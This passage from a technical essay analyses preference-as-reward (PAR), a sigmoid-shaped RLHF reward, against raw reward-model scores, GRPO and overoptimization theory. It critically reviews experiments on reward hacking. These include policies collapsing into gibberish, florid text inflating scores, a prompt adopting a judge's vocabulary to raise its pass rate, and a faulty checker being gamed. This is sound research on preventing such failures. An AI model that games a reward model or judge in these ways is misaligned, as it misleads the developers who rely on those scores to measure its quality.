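
The argument about weak regularization applies mainly to DPO. Azar and colleagues point out that ordinary RLHF is partly protected because a trained reward model does not fit deterministic preferences perfectly, so its scores stay finite. PAR uses such a reward model, so it also starts from finite scores.

PAR's default β of 0.005 is also very small. Rewards between 0 and 1 limit how much the best policy can change the starting model's odds between two answers, but with this β the limit is a factor of e²⁰⁰, too large to matter in practice. The sigmoid keeps the best policy close to the starting model's choices among answers that already score well, but elsewhere the policy can move almost as freely as it could with the raw score. For example, if two answers lead the reference answer by 6 and 7 points, their PAR rewards differ by 0.0016, and the best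 policy multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by about 1.4. With the raw score and the same β, it would multiply them by e²⁰⁰.

With the identity function, the choice of opponent also changes how much an improvement is worth, whereas under the log-odds function and the Bradley-Terry model, opponents only contribute a constant. Suppose two answers score 2 and 4. Against an opponent that scores 0, they are preferred with probabilities 0.88 and 0.98, a gap of 0.10. Against one that scores 3, the probabilities are 0.27 and 0.73, a gap of 0.46. With β at 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the better answer by 2.7 in the first case and by about 100 in the second. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026), which studies IPO, therefore treats the source of opponents and the model in the KL penalty as two separate choices. PAR uses the starting model for both.

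### The case for win rate

If the sigmoid changes which policies count as better, we need a way to decide which order is right. Zhang and Ranganath try to do this from the comparison data alone, by proposing two conditions that any measure of a model must meet to respect such data. First, when there is only one prompt, one answer and one opponent, the measure must rise with the chance that labelers prefer the answer. Second, when prompts, answers or opponents are mixed, the measure must be the average of its values for the parts, weighted by how common each part is.

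They prove that only one family of measures satisfies both:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[h\big(p(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big]$$

where h is any strictly increasing function. If h is the identity, this is the ordinary win rate. Other choices of h stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

The theorem doesn't settle the choice between PAR and the raw score, even though the paper's title mentions win rate. If h is the log-odds function and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the formula gives the mean score up to a constant. Policy A and policy B can each rank higher under a measure that meets both conditions. The theorem does show that the mean score needs an extra assumption, while the ordinary win rate makes sense for any set of preferences.

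Zhang and Ranganath also compared the log-odds, identity and logarithm in PPO training. They used Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with two datasets and four values of β. To measure win rates against the starting model, they used the same model that had supplied the training labels as the judge. None of the three functions was consistently best. With a Bradley-Terry reward model on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, log-odds won 70.5% of comparisons at its best setting, and the identity won 69.9% at its best. The logarithm stayed below 50% at every β. On OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations, the best results were 66.7% for log-odds, 62.0% for the identity and 63.1% for the logarithm.

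The identity function did not perform best, even though its objective was the win rate measured at the end. How well PPO optimized each objective seems to have mattered more than the choice of function, since the final training loss was a better predictor of the win rate. These runs also used a single opponent answer per update, which makes the preference estimate noisy.

### The case for strength of preference

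Whitfill and Slocum think comparisons are the wrong kind of data. In their main example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and another has slightly better style on two others. The second model wins two prompts out of three, but if the medical correction is worth 100 and each style improvement is worth 0.2, the first model is far better.

They turn this into an impossibility theorem with a short proof. In the proof, two developers agree on which answer is better for every prompt but disagree on how much each prompt matters. Two candidate models differ on two prompts, and each is better on one of them. Both developers would record the same comparisons, so any training algorithm would have to give them the same model, which would be the wrong choice for one of them. The theorem covers every method that uses only comparisons of answers, including ordinary RLHF. PAR uses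 the same data, so it has the same limit.

Whitfill and Slocum argue that the size of a reward model's score gap doesn't show how strongly people prefer one answer to another, as a defender of the raw score might claim. The Bradley-Terry model infers the gap from how often people choose one answer over the other. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone prefers sound medical advice to dangerous advice. If the choices are equally lopsided, the score gaps will be equally large, even if people care much more about the medical advice. Most datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, which isn't enough to show how often people would agree.

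Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) reach a similar interpretation mathematically in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*. They assume a labeler has an implicit probability distribution over answers and chooses between two answers in proportion to their probabilities. A perfectly trained reward model then scores each answer as the logarithm of its probability, plus a constant. This score describes how people choose, but not necessarily how much is at stake.

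To measure how strong preferences were, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other in over 25,000 pairs. The labelers reported that this took 6–10% longer than simply choosing an answer. In one experiment, labelers also said which of two models they preferred overall when the models differed on only three prompts. A version of DPO trained on the stated amounts picked the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for standard DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the version trained on amounts was right 92% of the time and standard DPO 33%.

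This is good evidence that preference strength contains useful information, though plain comparisons were enough in most cases. The results from full training runs were more modest. On held-out pairs, the two methods chose the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When each pair was weighted by the stated payment, the new method scored 56.7% and standard DPO 52.8%, but the new method did worse on pairs that differed only in style. Its win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts, was 5.9%, compared with 3.8% for standard DPO. The labelers never paid the amounts they stated, so their answers may differ from what they would really pay.

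### Rare but severe harm

Strength of preference matters most when a model is usually good and occasionally terrible. Suppose policy C always scores 0.6 points above the reference answer, while policy D scores 1 point above it in 99% of cases and 50 points below it in the other 1%.

| Policy | Mean score | Mean preference (sigmoid) | Mean log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always +1 | 1.00 | **0.731** | **−0.31** |
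| B: +4 or −1, equally often | **1.50** | 0.625 | −0.67 |
| C: always +0.6 | **0.60** | 0.646 | **−0.44** |
| D: +1 in 99% of cases, −50 in 1% | 0.49 | **0.724** | −0.81 |

*Bold marks the better policy in each pair, A against B and C against D.*

D has a higher mean preference than C, because a disastrous answer can lose only one comparison. Its reward is close to 0, but so is the reward for an answer only 5 points worse than the reference. C has the higher mean score and mean log-sigmoid. The log-sigmoid flattens only at high scores, so it ranks A and B as the sigmoid does, and C and D as the raw score does.

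With these scores, D loses its lead at a failure rate of 11.7% under mean preference, 0.8% under the mean score, and 0.25% under the log-sigmoid. If the −50 became −5,000, the threshold under mean preference would stay at 11.7%.

PAR still discourages the terrible answer, but only about as strongly as an ordinary bad one. If avoiding the terrible answer makes the other 99% of answers slightly worse, it may not raise the overall reward under PAR. That may be acceptable for a chatbot that writes birthday poems, but a developer would probably want C for one that answers questions about drug doses.

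The mean score gets this example right only if the answer that scored −50 is as bad as its score suggests. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a score 50 points below the reference answer's implies that about one labeler in 5 × 10²¹ would prefer the lower-scoring answer. No set of human comparisons could support such an estimate, so the score must come from the reward model's extrapolation. It could reflect a serious harm or be an error on an unusual but harmless answer. If it is an error, D is the better policy, and both the mean score and the log-sigmoid would wrongly reject it.

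Whitfill and Slocum's argument therefore supports only half of the objection to PAR. It gives a good reason to want the reward to reflect severity, but also a reason to doubt that the raw score measures severity, and keeping the score linear doesn't fix that. A developer worried about rare harm needs information from another source, such as stated strengths of preference or a separate reward for harmlessness.

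### What GRPO does to these trades

All these examples compare average rewards, which PPO trains a model to increase. GRPO divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, which changes the trade-offs between prompts before any sigmoid is applied.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derive GRPO's objective, ignoring its clipping. With two answers per group, the better answer gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, however far apart their scores are, so the raw score and PAR produce identical updates. With very large groups, GRPO maximizes the average improvement on each prompt divided by the standard deviation of the policy's rewards on that prompt. An improvement of 1 point counts twenty times as much on a prompt where the standard deviation is 0.1 as on one where it is 2.

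This removes the disagreement about A and B in a simple case. Suppose half the answers in every group come from A and half from B. On B's good prompts, B scores 4 and A scores 1, and GRPO turns these scores into advantages of 1 and −1. On the other prompts, B scores −1 and A scores 1, and their advantages are also −1 and 1. B's lead of 3 points and A's lead of 2 points now count equally, and the two policies tie. They would also tie with PAR's rewards.

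If GRPO samples a group of eight answers in which seven score 1 and one scores −50, the bad answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others gets 0.38. These advantages would be the same if the bad answer scored −5, or if the scores were first passed through PAR's sigmoid. The objection that PAR hides the severity of a failure therefore also applies to GRPO with raw scores.

GRPO also divides preference-based rewards by the group's standard deviation. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how an answer's mean preference score against the rest of its group can serve as the reward in ordinary GRPO. If half the answers to a prompt earn 0.52 and half earn 0.48, their advantages are 1 and −1, the same as if they had earned 0.95 and 0.05. A prompt whose answers the judge can hardly tell apart therefore affects the policy as much as one with a clear winner. Vojnovic and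 Yun show that subtracting the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation restores the average reward as the objective, and the choice between a score and a preference then matters as it does in PPO.

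## Why might a preference be harder to exploit than a score?

A predicted preference comes from the same reward model as the raw score, so it contains the same mistakes. If it is harder to exploit, that must be because the policy gains less from those mistakes. Three reasons to expect this are that very high scores are unreliable, that a bounded reward limits how far the policy can move, and that large rewards destabilize the critic. A less interesting explanation is that the sigmoid just weakens the training.

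### High scores are unreliable

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a policy is trained to maximize a reward model's score. Having people judge answers throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labeled by the gold model. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

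The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\mathrm{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{best\text{-}of\text{-}}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, for example, PPO's gain peaks at a divergence of 28 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) and falls to zero at 207. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data with N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, which suggests that where the peak falls depends more on the reward model than on the policy.

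Later measurements agree with this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also fits methods like DPO, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. They selected and reweighted stored answers rather than training a policy. The highest gold score they could reach with each proxy grew roughly in line with √log M, which increases by only 40% over that range. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

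More data is therefore a slow way to make high scores reliable, and giving those scores less weight looks like a sensible alternative. The sigmoid does this by flattening as an answer's lead over the reference answer grows, but that lead doesn't measure the risk of error. Fu and colleagues found that predicted preferences matched DeepSeek-V3's win rates up to about 0.8, above which the win rates dropped. For a single answer, a preference of 0.8 means a lead of 1.4 points. The sigmoid's slope there is 0.16, almost two-thirds of its maximum, so training still pushes the policy strongly towards higher scores.

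A weak reward model makes this worse. If its scores accurately reflect how little it can tell answers apart, the gaps between them are small. Most comparisons then fall on the steep, nearly straight part of the sigmoid, where PAR behaves much like a raw score divided by four. The sigmoid therefore gives the least protection when the reward model is wrong but the gaps between its scores are small.

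Training can also go wrong without any answer getting an unusually high score. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) describes a dataset that covers a good answer well but contains only one comparison with a poor one. If the poor answer is 1 point worse, a labeler still prefers it 27% of the time, and that single label can mislead the training. The paper proves that in such cases, however strong the penalty, DPO and IPO can end up more than 0.15 below the best available policy, on a quality scale from 0 to 1, with a probability of at least 10%. IPO matters here because its underlying objective is the bounded preference itself. The proof covers training on stored pairs in a problem with three answers, so it doesn't show that PAR fails in this way, but it does show that a bounded objective isn't enough by itself to prevent such failures.

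There is also a reason to flatten the curve even if the reward model's scores are correct. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the log-sigmoid reward, argue that improvements have diminishing returns. Slightly improving a very good answer matters less than fixing a bad one.

### A bounded reward limits how far the policy can move

Under a KL penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β). Dividing the probabilities of two answers to the same prompt cancels the normalizing constant:

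$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y' \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r(x,y')}{\beta}\right)$$

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the rewards for two answers differ by at most 1, so the odds of one answer against the other can rise by a factor of at most exp(1/β), which is 2.72 at β = 1. A raw score has no such limit, and a lead of 8 points at β = 1 multiplies the odds by about 2,981.

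How much this protects against an exploit depends heavily on β. The table shows the worst case for an exploit that the starting model produces once in a million answers, when the exploit earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0.

| β | Largest possible change in the odds | Largest possible share of answers with the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.0003% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |
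| 0.005 (PAR's default) | e²⁰⁰ | Almost 100% |

A bounded reward also limits the best policy's total KL divergence. PAR's average reward starts at 0.5 and cannot exceed 1, so the best policy's KL penalty is at most 0.5. Its divergence is therefore at most 0.5/β, which is 5 nats at β = 0.1 and 100 nats at PAR's default of β = 0.005. Keeping the best of 60,000 answers corresponds to only about 10 nats, so the limit at PAR's default is too loose to explain why a training run would avoid hacking.

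Limiting how far the model moves from its starting point also helps less when the exploit is already common. If 10% of the starting model's answers contain it, the share can reach 23% even at β = 1. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) argues that distance from the starting model doesn't determine how vulnerable a method is, since a small change can concentrate probability on a nearby exploit. In one of its cases, a revised prompt adopted an AI judge's preferred vocabulary and raised the judge's pass rate, which is also a bounded measure, from 23.1% to 80.0%, while precision in finding defects stayed the same.

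### Rare answers with enormous scores

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) makes the strongest theoretical case for a bounded reward. It studies heavy-tailed rewards, where the probability of exceeding a given value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that value rises. Extreme scores are then rare, but not rare enough for a KL penalty to control them.

Suppose the chance of a score above t under the starting model is 1/t³. A policy could raise the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%, which would add about 15 to the average score and give a KL divergence from the starting model of 0.15 nats. It could instead raise the chance of a score above 1,000,000 to one in 100,000, which would also add about 15 but give a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. By favoring even higher and rarer scores, the policy can get the same gain with a divergence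 that approaches zero.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when a reward is heavy-tailed with a finite average, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score despite a KL penalty. If the huge scores come from errors, the policy can do this while its answers are, on average, no better than before. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true quality, the best policy's true quality keeps growing as the KL penalty weakens, as long as quality has no upper limit.

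PAR blocks the strategy because no single answer can receive a reward above 1. Producing the exploit once in 100,000 answers would add at most 0.00001 to the average reward, instead of 15. This depends on PAR applying the sigmoid to each answer before averaging. Kwa and colleagues show that applying it to the average score would have the opposite effect. The policy could then reach nearly the maximum reward with a few extreme answers, and the KL penalty would push the rest back towards the starting model.

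It is less clear that current reward models have this problem. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that their score distributions mostly looked light-tailed. They also ran an automated search for token sequences with very high scores. A policy that used the best one in 1% of its answers would gain only about 0.02 points on average, while diverging from the original model by 13.35 nats. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and newer reward models may behave differently.

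Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain ordinary reward hacking, and independent random errors don't either. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score, but more slowly. For the gold score to fall, the errors must favor bad answers. When a user asked for slides on computer chips in aerospace and defense, Fu and colleagues' raw-score policy began its answer with "In enchanting architectural mosaics". The florid language presumably raised the score while making the answer useless. A bounded reward limits the reward for such an answer, but the answer can still receive a higher reward than a plain and useful one.

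### A steadier critic

In PPO, the critic learns by reducing the squared difference between its prediction and the return, which is the sum of the rewards from the current token onwards. A discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards:

$$G_t = \sum_{l=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,l-t}\, r_l$$

Large rewards make the return vary more, so it is harder to predict. Fu and colleagues prove that if every token's reward lies between −1 and 1 and γ is below 1, then

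$$\mathrm{Var}[G_t] \le \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The bound holds because the return can't exceed 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), in absolute value, and a quantity confined to an interval of width w has a variance of at most w²/4. But Fu and colleagues set γ to 1 in their experiments, which makes the bound infinite, and even at γ = 0.99 it is 10,000.

PAR gives the preference reward only once, at the last token, so with γ = 1 it adds a number between 0 and 1 to every return. The variance of such a number is at most 0.25. The KL penalties also add variance, but a run with raw scores has those penalties too.

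Low variance alone is not much of an advantage, though. Dividing every raw score by 100 reduces the variance by a factor of 10,000 without making good answers any easier to recognize. Scale also affects Fu and colleagues' training curves, where the critic's loss is lower and steadier with PAR. Squared error depends on the scale of the reward, so the loss would fall even if the critic's predictions were no more accurate relative to the differences between answers. A fairer measure would be the share of the variation in returns that the critic predicts.

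PAR keeps one extreme score from dominating the critic's update. Suppose one answer scores 40, the rest score between 0 and 3, and the critic predicts 1.5 for all of them. With raw scores, the outlier's squared error is about 1,482, while no other answer's exceeds 2.25. Under PAR, the outlier counts as one more clear win. Dividing all the scores by a constant would still let the outlier dominate.

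A bad critic can't fully explain reward hacking, because the same decline occurs with best-of-N sampling and DPO, which have no critic. But it may have made the hacking worse in Fu and colleagues' PPO runs. They saw no hacking when they trained with GRPO on raw scores, and they attribute this to GRPO's lack of a critic.

Their other theorem concerns the policy's update rather than the critic's. If a labeler prefers the new answer with probability σ(z), where z is its lead over the reference answer, training could use either the labeler's verdict, 1 or 0, or σ(z) itself as the reward. Both have the same mean, but the verdict adds random noise. At σ(z) = 0.75, the verdict has a variance of 0.19, while σ(z) has a variance of zero. Fu and colleagues prove that among all rewards whose mean is σ(z) for each answer, σ(z) itself gives the update with the lowest variance.

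They present this as a justification for the sigmoid, but the theorem compares only rewards that already have the sigmoid as their mean. The same proof would work for the raw score z, because z is the least noisy of all rewards with mean z. The theorem gives a good reason to use a probability instead of a coin flip with that probability when a judge can output either, but it doesn't favor a sigmoid over a raw score.

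### Is it just weaker optimization?

The sigmoid's slope is never more than 0.25, so an extra point of raw score adds at most 0.25 to PAR's reward. With the same β, the KL penalty therefore has more influence than it would in a raw-score run. When an answer ties with the reference, PAR with β = 0.005 balances score against distance roughly as a raw-score run with β = 0.02 would. When the answer leads by 4 points, the equivalent β is 0.28. PAR might therefore reduce hacking only because it optimizes the policy less.

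This also makes the earlier figure of 2,981 less impressive. If the raw-score run used β = 4 to match PAR's slope at a tie, a lead of 8 points would multiply the odds by 7.4, compared with 1.65 for PAR at β = 1. A difference remains, but most of the original gap came from using the same β for two rewards on different scales.

Some of Fu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they trained on the raw score, raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate. A larger KL coefficient increases the penalty for moving away from the starting model but doesn't bound the reward, although they count this result as evidence for bounded rewards. The average raw score in their PAR run also stayed below about 6, the level at which several other methods began to deteriorate, so we can't tell from that run whether PAR would have prevented deterioration at higher scores.

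Comparing PAR with the raw score at equal KL divergence from the starting model would help to separate the two explanations. Researchers would save many checkpoints from each run and plot true quality against KL divergence. If the curves coincided, PAR would be a slower route to the same policies, and stopping the raw-score run earlier would work just as well. If PAR's curve were higher, the shape of its reward would be leading to better policies at the same KL divergence.

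Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty itself in this way. Changing β made no measurable difference to the gold score at a given divergence, so the penalty acted like early stopping, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. They also advise against using KL divergence to compare different optimization methods, because PPO reaches a much higher divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement. PAR and raw-score training can both use PPO, which makes comparing them by divergence fairer. But a policy can also drift in ways that affect neither reward, so plotting quality against the average raw score as well would be sensible.

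In theory, the shape of the reward can matter even when policies diverge equally from the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives an ordinary answer with a score of 0 in 89.9% of cases, a good answer with a score of 2 in 10%, and a worthless exploit with a high score in 0.1%. The reference answer scores 0. Each row of the table uses the β that puts the best policy exactly 1 nat from the starting model.

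| Exploit's score | Reward | β | Good answers | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Raw score | 1.74 | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| 10 | PAR | 0.13 | 67.3% | 1.7% |
| 3 | Raw score | 0.68 | 65.6% | 2.8% |
| 3 | PAR | 0.13 | 67.9% | 1.2% |

PAR does much better when the exploit scores far above the good answer, because most of PAR's reward is available without the exploit. When the exploit scores only 1 point more, the two rewards lead to similar policies. PAR also loses its advantage if training optimizes too hard. With an exploit score of 10 and PAR's default β of 0.005, the optimal policy would produce the exploit almost every time, so a real run would have to stop well before reaching that policy to avoid the exploit.

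Fu and colleagues don't report a comparison at equal divergence, so their experiments don't show how much of PAR's effect comes from the shape of the reward. A first test would take little compute with the method that Aouad and colleagues used. For each of 128 prompts, they stored 8,192 answers with proxy and gold scores, then gave each answer a weight that grew exponentially with its proxy score. This approximates the best policy under a KL penalty without any training, and the divergence can be calculated directly from the weights. Repeating the calculation with PAR's rewards would show whether the sigmoid gives better answers at the same divergence, without a critic or PPO settings affecting the result.

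## What did the direct tests of the shaped score find?

Fu and colleagues ran the main test of PAR themselves. The January 2026 version of their paper covers two base models, Gemma2-2B and Meta's Llama3-8B. The datasets were UltraFeedback-Binarized, with about 33,000 training examples, and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue dataset, with about 43,000.

They fine-tuned each base model on the chosen answers for two epochs (passes through the data), trained a reward model for one epoch, and then ran PPO for one epoch. The reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. The KL coefficient was 0.005, and they tuned the other settings so that the proxy reward kept growing. These settings suit a study of reward hacking, but a developer who wanted the best model from a raw score would probably have chosen gentler ones.

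DeepSeek-V3 compared the policy's answers with the starting model's ten times per epoch, on a test set of at most 256 prompts. It judged each pair in both orders to cancel any bias toward the first or second answer. DeepSeek-V3 also judged answers on the two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench. The AlpacaEval win rates are also against the starting model, so they can't be compared with those on the public leaderboard.

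PAR competed with seven other methods. Four of them transform the score: clipping, min-max scaling, mean-deviation scaling and the log-sigmoid reward. The other three change the reward model:

- WARM averages the weights of several reward models, five in this study, trained with different learning rates and random seeds.
- ODIN gives the reward model two outputs, one meant to absorb the effect of length and one for quality, and trains the policy only on the second.
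- Reg adds a penalty on large scores to the reward model's training loss.

### The end of the run and the best checkpoint

The table shows results for Gemma2-2B on UltraFeedback. AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled percent win rates against the starting model. The "best" columns use the checkpoint with the highest test-set win rate during the epoch.

| Method | AlpacaEval, end | AlpacaEval, best | MT-Bench, end | MT-Bench, best | Answer length, end |
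|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0 | 50.0 | 4.56 | 4.56 | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1 | 70.5 | 1.93 | 4.94 | 2,008 |
| WARM | 60.7 | 70.0 | 4.73 | 4.83 | 1,073 |
| ODIN | 0.0 | 69.0 | 1.36 | 5.06 | 3,672 |
| Reg | 0.0 | 69.4 | 1.45 | 4.74 | 1,868 |
| Mean-deviation | 0.0 | 69.9 | 1.51 | 4.90 | 3,183 |
| Clipping | 0.0 | 70.6 | 1.26 | 4.92 | 3,096 |
| Min-max | 67.0 | 69.0 | 4.88 | 4.81 | 1,159 |
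| Log-sigmoid | 47.6 | 72.2 | 4.82 | 4.89 | 1,556 |
| PAR | **70.8** | 69.4 | **5.06** | 4.89 | 1,207 |

By the end of the epoch, five of the nine runs have collapsed and no longer give a usable model. One of them used ODIN, which was designed to control length but produced the longest answers. The methods differ much less at their best checkpoints, where all nine score between 69% and 72% and PAR ranks seventh.

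PAR therefore delayed the collapse without producing a better model than the raw score did at its peak. Fu and colleagues list the lack of any gain in peak performance as a limitation. They attribute it to PAR leaving the best possible policy unchanged and only making shortcuts harder to find. The best policy does stay the same when nothing limits the policy's answers, but PAR can change it when a KL penalty forces trade-offs between prompts.

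This makes early stopping the obvious alternative to PAR. Comparing ten checkpoints on 256 prompts in both orders takes at most 5,120 calls to a judge, which is little work compared with a training run. Training on the raw score and stopping at the best checkpoint would then have produced a model about as good as PAR's. But early stopping requires a judge that the developer trusts more than the reward model, and someone has to keep checking. PAR is more useful when these checks are slow or unreliable, or when the run has to continue because the policy is still learning something else.

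The log-sigmoid reward also did better than its classification as a failure suggests. Its final policy had lost most of its gains, but it still won 53.8% of AlpacaEval comparisons before the correction for length and scored higher than WARM's on MT-Bench. Its output was far from the gibberish that resulted from training on the raw score.

### How large is PAR's lead?

The paper's abstract claims a lead of at least 5 percentage points over competing methods on AlpacaEval, but the results table doesn't support this. PAR leads min-max scaling by 3.8 points with the length correction (70.8 against 67.0) and by 4.4 without it (75.4 against 70.9). It leads by more than 5 points only over WARM and the methods below it.

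Even the smaller lead is uncertain. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so if they are independent samples, sampling error alone gives the difference between the two plain win rates a standard error of about 2.2 points. The table gives one score per method, with no spread across random seeds, and another run of either method could score differently. PAR's own results show some of this noise, since the checkpoint that did best on the 256 test prompts scored 1.4 points lower on AlpacaEval than the final one.

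The collapses are a different matter. No plausible sampling error turns 70% into 0.1%.

### Which part of PAR does the work?

Fu and colleagues argue for a bounded reward that rises quickly and then levels off. Their results support a bound, but a bound alone isn't enough. Clipping keeps every reward within one standard deviation of the running mean, yet training with clipping still collapsed. A fixed ceiling, which replaced every score above 5 with 5, did reduce hacking. Clipping probably failed because its limit, unlike the fixed ceiling, moves up as the policy's scores rise, so the policy can always gain more reward.

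They also built a curve to violate their second principle, a steep sigmoid shifted three points to the right:

$$r_{\mathrm{RL}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-3(d-3)}}$$

Here d is the lead over the reference answer. At a tie (d = 0), the slope is about 0.0004, compared with 0.25 for PAR, so the policy gets almost no guidance at first. The slope peaks at d = 3 and is close to zero again by d = 5. The policy started with lower win rates and hacked the reward later in the run, although the reward never exceeded 1. This is reasonable evidence that where the curve is steep matters. But the shift changes both the early and late parts of the curve, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

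Runs with one to ten reference answers per prompt had similar win rates, but a sigmoid of the raw score with no reference answer did much worse than PAR with one. Using one reference answer instead of ten reduces the number of answers the starting model has to write for the UltraFeedback prompts from about 330,000 to 33,000.

The seven baselines omit an obvious comparison, Shen and colleagues' contrastive reward, which subtracts the mean reference score without applying a sigmoid. We therefore know that the sigmoid does poorly without the subtraction, but not how well the subtraction does alone. PAR's advantage over the raw score could come more from the reference answers than the method's name suggests, at least under PPO, where the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores makes the critic's task harder.

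The length penalty also complicates the comparison. The code applies it before every transformation, so the raw-score run presumably had it too. That makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that the raw-score policy collapsed despite the penalty, and that nobody knows how long PAR's answers would have been without it.

The closest thing to a test of whether PAR works only by weakening optimization is a raw-score run with a larger KL coefficient of 0.1. Its proxy reward stayed at about the same level as PAR's, but PAR had the higher win rate throughout, as one would expect if the shape of the reward matters. I think this is weak evidence because each curve comes from one run, a win rate on 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 points, and equal proxy rewards don't imply equal KL divergence.

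### Calibration, longer runs and a larger model

In the runs where Fu and colleagues transformed the score, predicted preferences matched DeepSeek-V3's win rates up to about 0.8, beyond which the win rates dropped suddenly. In the runs where they changed the reward model, the two never matched, and the win rates showed no such drop.

PAR avoided the drop because its policy didn't push the predicted preference far beyond 0.8. This is slightly odd, since PAR directly maximizes that preference, while the raw-score run increased it only as a by-product. It happens because PAR's gains shrink as the preference approaches 1. PAR doesn't make the reward model's predictions above 0.8 more accurate, so a policy trained for long enough could still push the preference into that range.

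The longer runs give mixed evidence on how soon that happens. Fu and colleagues trained the three most successful methods on Gemma2-2B for a second epoch. Min-max scaling and WARM lost their gains, while PAR kept a high win rate to the end. Min-max scaling may have failed later because, like clipping, it has a moving scale.

With Llama3-8B on HH-RLHF, however, PAR began to show reward hacking before the end of one epoch. Its win rate stayed above 60% from step 10,000 to step 30,000 and then declined, though it remained among the top three methods. PAR showed no reward hacking over the full epoch with Llama3-8B on UltraFeedback or Gemma2-2B on HH-RLHF, so it failed in one of the four settings.

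Fu and colleagues suspect that the sigmoid's approach to its upper limit caused the decline. Their PPO code may have contributed, because it normalizes advantages, which usually means rescaling them across a batch to a standard deviation of 1. When most rewards are close to 1, this rescaling enlarges the small remaining differences, including those caused by the reward model's mistakes. It also enlarges the KL penalties, so the pull towards the starting model still grows relative to the preference reward, but the updates don't shrink with the sigmoid's slope.

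### The test with GRPO

Fu and colleagues also trained Gemma2-2B on UltraFeedback with GRPO, using five answers per prompt. The raw score, min-max scaling and mean-deviation scaling gave similar curves, as expected, because GRPO cancels linear transformations. PAR did slightly better for part of the run.

No reward hacking appeared, even with the raw score. Win rates fell in the later stages, both with and without PAR, but the proxy reward fell too. The reward model still correctly scored the worse answers lower, so the decline came from a failure to optimize the score rather than a flaw in it.

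Fu and colleagues attribute the absence of hacking in the GRPO experiment to GRPO's normalization of rewards within each group. That can't be a general explanation, because *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a GRPO run in which a faulty checker's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Since GRPO has no critic, the same run shows that removing the critic doesn't prevent hacking either. It is safer to conclude only that this combination of model, reward model and settings didn't lead to hacking. Because no hacking occurred, the experiment provides little evidence about whether PAR prevents it.

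### Earlier experiments

In 2024, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested the log-sigmoid reward, one of the two methods that came before PAR. They trained models to be helpful, harmless, or both, and used other language models as judges. They reported higher win rates than with the raw score at similar KL divergences. Fu and colleagues' study lacks this type of comparison. The result favors a curved reward, although the log-sigmoid curve has no lower limit.

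In the same year, Shen and colleagues reported that the contrastive reward improved on ordinary PPO, according to both GPT models and human judges. Their reward is linear and unbounded, so the improvement can't have come from flattening high scores. This result adds to the suspicion that part of PAR's benefit comes from comparing an answer with the starting model's answers.

In Zhang and Ranganath's PPO runs, the preference itself was never the best reward. This agrees with the best-checkpoint results for PAR, where stopping training at the right time removed most of the differences between methods.

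### Tests by other groups

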